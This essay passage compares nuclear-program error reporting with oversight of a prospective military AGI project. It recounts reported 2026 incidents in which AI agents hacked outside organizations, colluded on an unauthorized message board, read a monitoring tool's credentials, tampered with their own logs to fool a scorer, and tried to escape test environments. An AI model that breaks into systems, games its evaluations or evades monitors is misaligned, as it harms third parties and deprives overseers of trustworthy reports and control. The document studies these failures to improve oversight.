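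Researchers of high-reliability organizations thought Sagan had misrepresented them by treating their work as an optimistic theory that good organization could prevent accidents. Todd La Porte, who co-wrote the aircraft carrier study, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that they had never promised this. Even a remarkably reliable organization could still have a terrible accident. The researchers wanted to know how some organizations failed so much less often than expected, and what it took to keep doing so.

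Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied the idea to Rickover's program in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995). They argued that a strong shared culture on nuclear submarines supported the formal rules, so that crews could cope with a technology that Perrow would have considered too complex and tightly coupled to be safe. Their explanation is plausible, but it starts from the program's success, so it cannot also be evidence that the success was more than luck.

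La Porte's reply makes his position more reasonable and brings it closer to Perrow's. If reliable organizations can still have accidents, the two sides differ mainly over how much good management can reduce the risk, and a program with no accidents cannot settle that. Each side can also explain away cases that don't fit its theory. Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet, and his opponents can say that an organization that fails was no longer highly reliable.

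The Navy's old incident reports would be a better test than the accident count. Sagan could write his book because the Air Force had declassified many of its records from the 1950s and 1960s. If historians could compare naval incident reports from the same period with deck logs, repair records and the memories of retired crews, they could estimate how many dangerous mistakes were never reported to Rickover.

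## Do lessons from warheads and reactors carry over to AGI?

Engineers understand naval reactors well, but nobody understands today's AI models nearly as well, and AGI does not exist yet. This difference would limit the lessons for AGI even if historians could settle how safe naval reactors have been. The analogy is weakest where the nuclear programs relied on understanding the technology, and considerably stronger where they relied on people telling each other about mistakes.

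### Four differences between the technologies

Reactor engineers can calculate how much heat a core will produce when a control rod rises an inch, and specify the temperatures and pressures the plant must stay within. Weapon designers can work toward a one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation because they know the parts and can test how often each one fails. AI developers train a model rather than designing its behavior part by part. They adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on a large set of tasks, but they cannot then calculate how it will act in a situation unlike those tasks. There is no accepted way to show that a model meets a one-in-a-billion limit on dangerous actions.

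Reactors have surprised people too. The investigators of the SL-1 explosion never established why the control rod rose, but they could work out roughly how far. When an AI model behaves strangely, people usually can't work out even that much about what happened.

Reactor designs also last for decades, so a lesson about a valve stays useful for as long as ships carry that valve. AI companies replace their models within months. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it then deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers. By November, according to Inc. Russia, people were asking when OpenAI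 would release GPT-6.2 Astra. What staff had learned about the July models' behavior might not apply to that model.

Another difference is that a warhead spends most of its life in storage, and its custodians do well if nothing happens. An AGI project exists to produce something new, usually in competition with others, so every halt sets it back. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity." A military project would have no customers to lose, but its commander could still fear falling behind a rival state. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since Rickover built his first reactors during an arms race and still stopped work when equipment was not good enough.

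In an AGI project, the trained model's weights resemble a stored warhead. These are the numbers that make up the model, and they fit in a computer file, so anyone who steals the file has the model. Two-person rules and signed custody would suit the file fairly well, but counting would not reveal a theft, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

The last difference is that a model can give a false account of itself because training has favored whatever earns a good score. Reactor instruments can also mislead, as one did at Three Mile Island, but a faulty gauge does not depend on who is looking or what they will do about the reading. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the July attack, found that the agents put most of their effort into convincing an automated scorer that they had solved their test problems legitimately. According to Forlini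 (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, this included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions."

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's investigators found training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. The agents had also read credentials belonging to one of the company's monitoring tools. A reactor has no access to its own alarms, so the closest naval parallel is the crew of USS Hampton, who skipped the water tests and recorded false results. Some of what the Navy knows about auditing people may therefore be useful for auditing models, above all that nobody should rely on records that the people or models being audited can edit.

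### The dispute over engineering practice

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought in 2021 that AI developers could manage the danger by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" made by otherwise very smart people. He meant people who worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and he counted himself among them. In 2022 he added that developers should write a specification, even if doing so was very difficult. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable there.

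The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes and answers these remarks. Its author, an AGI safety researcher, previously spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not do that work himself and does not claim expertise in it, but he saw how his colleagues did it.

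As he describes the method, engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They build mathematical models that predict its performance from the properties of its components, including how often those components fail. They then run tests designed to produce a lot of data, not just a pass or a fail, because a mismatch between data and prediction can reveal something they overlooked. Careful assembly and inspection follow. The method depends on competent people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and on an organization that analyzes its faults and near misses.

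He thinks the method fails for AGI at the first step, which is specifying what the system must do. The sensor had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise below a set limit. He asks the reader to imagine an AGI told to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance.

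The author argues that listing only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, would not work because a capable system would find loopholes in any such list, however long. He adds that if developers could make it obey the spirit of the list, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. That seems too quick, because people who sincerely want to behave well still disagree about hard cases, and both people and models can learn from a long document what its writers would want. But he is right that writing a rule does not make a model follow it.

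He still considers the probe engineers' practices the bare minimum for AGI. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and he argues that AGIs will also face a first time when they could seize power irreversibly and no safe test has reproduced the situation. But nobody knows how to apply the engineers' practices to AGI, and the specification would probably have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions. He blames the companies racing to build AGI, including OpenAI, for lacking the ability, culture and time to follow such practices.

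Readers who replied to the post defended more of Achiam's position. One pointed out that much of the safety work on products such as ChatGPT is already writing a very long specification, which grows as the models improve. Another suggested that developers could make narrow tasks extremely reliable, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time, much as car makers build safer vehicles without solving every traffic problem. The author compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, since the 99.99 percent success rate would apply only to the test conditions.

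Their disagreement depends on how much the conditions AGI works under will differ from those it was tested under. Achiam's approach looks sensible for a system that does familiar tasks under supervision, but much weaker for one that invents its own tasks, and a state would probably want AGI partly because it can do that.

A third reader, who had worked on highly reliable computer systems, hoped developers could make an AGI safer by having copies of it check each other, since a data center would run many copies. Suppose one copy does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, and two others review its work, each missing the danger one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets past both reviewers once in a billion runs, which is also the figure weapon designers aim for.

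At Minot, several checks failed together because everyone shared the same mistaken belief. Copies of one model could fail together for a similar reason, since they share their training, and they could also collude. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorized message board during OpenAI's tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that recruit each other can't serve as independent checks, so reviewers built by another company might work better.

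Other people in AI safety have looked for lessons in how high-reliability organizations manage their staff. The usual examples, aircraft carriers and power plants, do much the same work every day and their mistakes tend to show quickly, while researchers may not learn for months that an experiment went wrong. Organizations also change slowly. Genesis Health System, an Iowa hospital group, reported that it had eliminated serious safety events, but this took its management eight or nine years, and its definition of such an event was rather vague. An AI company that waited until it had nearly built AGI would not have time for a change on that scale.

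Copying these organizations could even do harm. If managers adopt checklists that do not fit research, staff will learn to tick boxes without thinking, as Army officers did with training they had no time to complete. People who get used to ignoring pointless rules may start to ignore important ones too.

### How private companies have handled incidents

The private companies that build the most capable models are the obvious alternative to a military AGI project. Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how well these companies find and disclose their own failures.

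In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later admitted that the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July had not known about the message board. The company has no ranks or military law, yet the information did not reach the people who needed it. Staff may have failed to connect the warnings, as people did at Minot. However, a company's account of its own failure is not the best source on whether staff felt free to speak.

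Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers. In a public statement on 21 July, it credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings of May and June, which it disclosed on 26 August.

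The Australian case took much longer. In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity, but did not tell the agency that ran the portal until 10 September. It did so by emailing a mailbox meant for tips from the public. The company explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

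Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information." He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting an error it could probably have kept secret.

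The Australian government then showed how slowly a civilian bureaucracy can pass bad news to its leaders. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in November to build a timeline. Staff did not read the email until the afternoon after it arrived. They confirmed the problem four days later and marked its impact as "low." The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

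Anthropic, a rival AI company, looked for similar problems because OpenAI had disclosed its own. It searched more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Nine days after OpenAI's statement, it announced that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations. Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). The intrusions took place between April and July (OECD, 2026, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*), so Anthropic missed them for up to three months and then found them within days of deciding to look.

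Google's record is harder to assess. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It gives no date for discovery or disclosure, and the claim needs confirmation because its details closely resemble Anthropic's case.

In a newer case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and on 20 October about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch noticed the activity on its own. Trajectory said it had used a Gemini model, but Epoch could not verify this.

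In another case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had probably known about the posts and shut the agents down.

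| Incident in 2026 | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI by 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
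| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Before September | Apparently known inside OpenAI; no date given | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | April to July | Anthropic, between 21 and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google model at three companies (unconfirmed) | May | No date given | No date given | Unclear |
| Trajectory Labs agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI; no date given | By 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |

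### What the companies count and who checks

The public cases are a small and uneven sample. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. In one set of such tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. A company that does hundreds of thousands of runs will record thousands of incidents even at low rates.

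California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI replied that every large AI developer faces such risks and that the suit singles out one company, Inc. Russia reported.

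These totals have the same weakness as the Navy's incident counts and the error rates in Edmondson's hospital units. Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. Its long list of incidents may partly reflect that effort, so it is not good evidence that OpenAI is more careless than a company with a short list.

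The companies also had few agreed rules about what to report. OpenAI said that neither it nor anyone else had a clear standard for disclosing misaligned behavior, meaning actions that developers did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that OpenAI had signed a European code that sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for reporting other serious harm. But those reports go to authorities, not the public, and thousands of strange posts on an abandoned wiki do not clearly fit either category.

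Outside checks have been brief. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study the July attack but limited them to about a week of events and a few days in its offices. By comparison, government auditors spent 14 months on Naval Reactors' land-based facilities before their 1991 report. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of its own audit. METR was more positive, calling its access to about 1,300 agent transcripts an excellent precedent. In November OpenAI announced a trial that would give four outside groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, though it kept the right to withhold some material.

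On this evidence, private companies set a fairly low standard, which a military project might meet without being especially good. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to learn that its own agents were responsible, while the Air Force's six warheads were out of proper custody for about a day and a half. But the companies publicly disclosed many errors that had done little visible damage within months, and the military has often been slower. The records Scott Sagan needed for his account of nuclear near misses became available only after about 30 years, and the Air Force refused to release its report on the missile that a maintenance team from F.E. Warren Air Force Base damaged in 2014.

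Much of the 2026 record also exists because outsiders such as Hugging Face, the wiki researchers and the Australian prime minister could speak without OpenAI's permission. If agents from a secret military project broke into another agency's computers, everyone who noticed might have a duty to keep quiet.

### Which lessons survive

Rules that depend on understanding the machine carry over poorly for now. Naval Reactors designs for the worst credible circumstances, but AI developers cannot yet say what those circumstances are. OpenAI had described the setting of its July tests as "highly isolated." A submarine crew stops work when conditions do not match the written procedure. AI researchers who followed this rule would stop constantly, because they are often doing something for the first time.

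Lessons about people carry over better, since the failures of 2026 were partly familiar ones. Naval Reactors would have sent a written report on the May activity to its director and to others who might see the same thing, but the OpenAI leaders who needed that information in July did not have it. Someone with technical authority also has to be ready to stop a run, and should not be the person who needs its results. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent outside its test environment within minutes, but that the run went on for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

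Even these lessons carry over only partly. A sailor can tell that a valve is slow because the procedure states how long it should take. An engineer who sees a model do something odd often has no such standard, so she must decide whether it is worth reporting before anyone has defined the problem. Protecting her from punishment helps only if she recognizes that she has something to report.

The volume of reports is another obstacle. Rickover could take copies of his staff's letters home at night, but no director could read tens of thousands of incidents from a few months of AI testing. OpenAI uses its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of records, which may be the only practical way to search them. But those models could share the faults they are looking for, so people would still need to read some of the original records, including runs the models had marked as normal.

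## Error reporting in a military AGI project

Someone in an AGI project has to decide in advance which reports must reach its leaders, and how. Plans for a national project devote far more space to spies, computer chips and rival states than to error reporting. Of four proposals published in 2024 and 2025, only one sets out a reporting system in detail.

### What the proposals provide

In "The Project", a chapter of his widely read 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might join it through defense contracts, much as Boeing works for the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to be the most powerful military weapon at first, and argued that democratic governments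 should control it as they control armies. He wanted a "sane chain of command" and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner imagines leaders looking at ambiguous safety measurements. They must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months to be more confident, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. The scenario illustrates the pressure on a commander well, but Aschenbrenner does not explain how the measurements would reach him. The researchers would also be constantly monitored and less free to leave, making them more like the Army captains who could not quit when their orders became absurd. Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

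*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposed a public, civilian-led program modeled on Apollo. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, who had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, thought that secret, centralized development would concentrate power, damage public trust and risk a military race with China. Their program would pay for safety research, but they did not describe how a researcher would report a problem. Openness would let outsiders notice errors and speak about them, but it would not be enough. NASA was a public, civilian agency when its engineers' worries about the space shuttle Columbia failed to reach the managers running the mission.

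*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Dozens of people in government and the AI companies complained to Harris and Harris that officials got their information from a company's leaders and policy staff, while engineers who wanted to share concerns could not get permission. Harris and Harris therefore wanted a project's overseers to talk to its researchers "directly and constantly." They also wanted a duty to report, protection for researchers whose assessments differ from their managers', and the power to halt development if the system looked too hard to control. Once an AI became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone, a restriction similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

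These measures conflict with another aim of Harris and Harris, who expected security to require that only a small group know the facts behind major decisions. A smaller group has fewer people who can recognize when one of those facts is wrong.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, put reporting first among seven safety features. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk. For urgent warnings, she would adapt CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half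 hours to less than one hour.

A researcher who disagreed with her superiors could use a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case, and the employee can appeal. A surrogate can present the argument so that the employee stays anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, to oversee the project. Before the project trained a larger model or deployed a new one, the technical team would have to convince the board that doing so was safe.

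This is the only one of the four proposals in which a report reaches someone who must answer it. But nobody has tried it, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that experts disagree even about who would be qualified to sit on the board.

### Government arrangements in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government had announced no project like these. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but is voluntary.

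Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates policy and will do no AI research of its own, although the name suggests a military unit. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

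The force will also examine how people now report AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton has emphasized speed in public, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." That emphasis could discourage people from asking to delay a milestone.

The government's new vocabulary can make its projects sound more advanced than they are. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Trump has ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence," although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. In November the Pentagon changed the name of the office Martell once led to the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programs continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon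 Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The military is nevertheless a close customer of the companies that build the most capable models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that Biddle's publication sued to obtain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun to deploy models adapted for military use. Adapting a company's model is a much smaller role than officers would have in a military AGI project, where they would decide what to train and when it is safe.

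A bill introduced on 10 November would give the military a larger role in reviewing AI models. Under an executive order from June, companies can choose to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The bill would require them to submit models and information about their safety tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy without them if the government missed its deadline.

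The bill's prospects are unclear. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were resisting a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. Crowell & Moring (2026) predicted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that divided government would leave the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

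### A faulty test two weeks before a milestone

Suppose a military AGI project wants to let a new model work on the project's own computers. The project's rules allow this only if the model tries to disable the software that monitors it in no more than 2 percent of test runs. The testers ran the model 1,000 times and counted ten attempts, or 1 percent. The commander will decide in two weeks.

A junior researcher rereads the logs and finds that 600 of the runs crashed before the model could touch the monitor. The scoring program counted every crash as a pass. Excluding the crashes, there were ten attempts in 400 usable runs, or 2.5 percent, which is over the limit. She is not certain the new figure is right either, because the crashes may not have been random. Fixing and rerunning the test would take three weeks.

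In an organization like the missile wings before the 2014 reforms, she could easily decide not to pass the report on. She helped write the scoring program, and an error on her record would rank her below colleagues who have none. Some of those colleagues may already know that the program's scores are generous and have benefited from them, so passing the report on would expose them too.

If she reports the error, her section chief hears about it first. He has already told his superior that the test is complete. He can stop the report without lying by asking her to look into it after the review. If he passes it on, he might call it a scoring discrepancy that affects some runs, which is true but leaves out that the corrected result breaks the limit. The officer above him is preparing a slide that marks each test green or red, and a discrepancy is not enough to mark a test red.

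Outside inspectors arrive the following week and, using a checklist, confirm that the team completed 1,000 runs and that a supervisor signed the form. The researcher could still complain to the inspector general, but under the rules Hegseth announced in 2025 she would have to give her name, and the inspector general's office could take one of the two weeks to decide whether her complaint was credible. The commander approves the model, sincerely believing that the figure is 1 percent.

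In an organization built like Naval Reactors, she would have to report the crashes as a departure from the procedure, and the official in charge of testing would suspend the result. The testers, the model's builders and the director's resident representative would meet promptly to find out what had happened. The representative and the laboratory would each write to the director, so a section chief worried about the schedule could not stop both letters. The laboratory would have to include any dissenting opinions in its letter.

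The reporting could still fail at several points. She may have no procedure for deciding how many crashes make a test invalid, and may assume that 600 is normal. If whoever ran the test had deleted the crashed runs to tidy up the data, the representative and the laboratory would both send the director the same wrong number, as could have happened with the false water tests on USS Hampton. The experts at the meeting might wrongly decide that the crashes did not matter. Or the director might read everything and approve the model anyway, but he would do so knowing about the problem.

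The comparison favors Naval Reactors because it sets that program's written rules against the missile wings' actual habits. Sailors at Charleston cheated even though they worked under those rules.

The case also shows a weakness in Hastings-Woodhouse's automatic reports. A rule that teams must report a dangerous capability when a test detects it will not work if the test is broken. The researcher would have to rely on the regular reports, the internal auditors or the dissent channel.

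### Whistleblowing in classified work

A researcher at a private company could go to the public if her superiors ignored her, though she might lose a lot by doing so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. On a classified project, a researcher who gave reporters the details of a secret test could go to prison.

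Classification also limits what the law protects. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civilian employees, but it does not protect them if they publicly disclose information that an executive order requires them to keep secret. They may take such information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. The act does not cover the staff of intelligence agencies such as the NSA. These employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress, but a difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. A separate law protects what service members lawfully tell an inspector general or a member of Congress.

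A military AGI project could employ people from all these groups, as well as contractors, so two colleagues who found the same fault might have different rights. A defense law for 2013 gave contractors some protection, which Congress made permanent in 2016. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, that protection applies to reports of "a substantial and specific danger." The researcher with the faulty test would struggle to meet that standard, because she has found that nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether the law protects employees who use dissent channels.

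Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the faulty test, though it would also protect more people who turn out to be wrong.

Another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses or substantial dangers. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after its sponsor failed to speed it through the Senate in September. It would probably not protect an officer on a military project.

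A researcher with strong legal protection can still lose her security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but appeals mostly stay within the executive branch. A researcher without a clearance cannot enter the building, so her managers would need no other reason to remove her.

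Secrecy also makes her report harder to check, because the surrogate and everyone on the review panel would need access to the same secrets. If only four people understand the scoring program, withholding her name would do little to hide who complained.

### Seven provisions and their costs

The nuclear programs' experience suggests several ways to help a report like hers get through. One is to appoint a technical director for a fixed term, who could postpone a milestone without expecting to be fired. Naval Reactors' eight-year term may be too long for AI, since a director appointed eight years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed. A term of five or six years would still outlast a presidential term. A fixed term would also make it harder to remove a bad director.

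The director could answer to two departments, perhaps Defense and Energy, so that a defense secretary in a hurry could not dismiss him unilaterally. But this arrangement would also protect a director who wanted to move faster than was safe, and he could play the two departments against each other, as Rickover did. Both secretaries would also work for the same president, who might be in a hurry too.

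Resident inspectors could have caught the faulty test themselves by examining the raw logs and repeating some of the runs. The main drawback is staffing. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few experts know both AI and auditing, and those who become inspectors will have less time for safety research. Each inspector is also one more person who could leak secrets or grow too friendly with the staff.

More inspectors would not necessarily help, as the missile wings learned, and more paperwork might not either. Yang describes a job candidate who complained to Rickover that his base had to file pointless monthly reports on its motorboats' gasoline use. Rickover told him to remove the reminder for the reports from the files of his boss's secretary, and hired him after he did.

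A channel outside the chain of command would let the researcher go around her section chief. A panel of three might need more than two weeks to settle a technical dispute, so the project would have to postpone the milestone until the panel had finished. Some people would use the channel to reopen arguments they had fairly lost, and managers would resent this. The panel would need permission to reject weak cases quickly, without labeling the people who brought them troublemakers.

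Someone who helped write the scoring program needs protection even when the mistakes she reports are her own. The project could promise not to punish honest errors that people report promptly, while still punishing anyone who falsifies a result. But a spy could damage a test on purpose and report it as an accident, so security officers would have to investigate some honest people, to whom the investigation could feel much like a punishment.

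Hastings-Woodhouse would give all technical staff the authority to stop a training run. A designated official would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

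False alarms would probably be tolerable. If each of 300 researchers wrongly stopped the main training run for one hour a year, the project would lose 300 hours, or 3.4 percent of the year, plus the time needed to restart. Sabotage is more worrying. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and auditors would decide quickly, but that might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. Neither version helps with the faulty test, because no training run is under way. The researcher needs authority to suspend a test result, which would disrupt the project much less than stopping a run.

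The project should also keep test results out of promotion decisions, much as the Air Force did for missile officers, so that nobody has a reason to prefer a program that scores too generously. Managers would then have to judge researchers by reading their work, which takes time and technical knowledge. The rule would be hardest to apply at the top, because a commander who delivers a working AGI will be rewarded whatever the personnel rules require, so at a minimum the people who run the safety tests should not work for the commander.

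### A leader who wants bad news

A skeptic could reply that these provisions will fail unless the leader wants to hear bad news. Rickover read his staff's letters because he chose to. Another director with the same powers and the same long term in office could leave the letters unread and promote the inspectors who sent good news. The long term would then make that director harder to remove.

Defenders of the design can point out that the program survived Rickover's departure. The director's long term and the two-department structure have remained in place for more than 40 years since he left because the law protects them, and his successors kept up the interviews and the letters.

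This is a good reply, but Rickover had more than 30 years to choose and train his successors, so the law preserved an office that already had its habits. An AGI project could have a similar law on its first day, but it would have to build the habits while its models were changing every few months. The choice of the first director would therefore matter even more than it does at Naval Reactors. If the Senate had to confirm the director, as Aschenbrenner suggested for key officials, senators could ask the nominee to describe a time he had stopped work his superiors wanted finished.

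The law can also make bad news harder to ignore. It could require the researcher's report to go to the director, the auditors and the board at the same time, and require the director to answer it in writing. A director who wanted to ignore the 600 crashes could still approve the model, but he could not claim that nobody had told him, and the board would have time to overrule him before the model was deployed.
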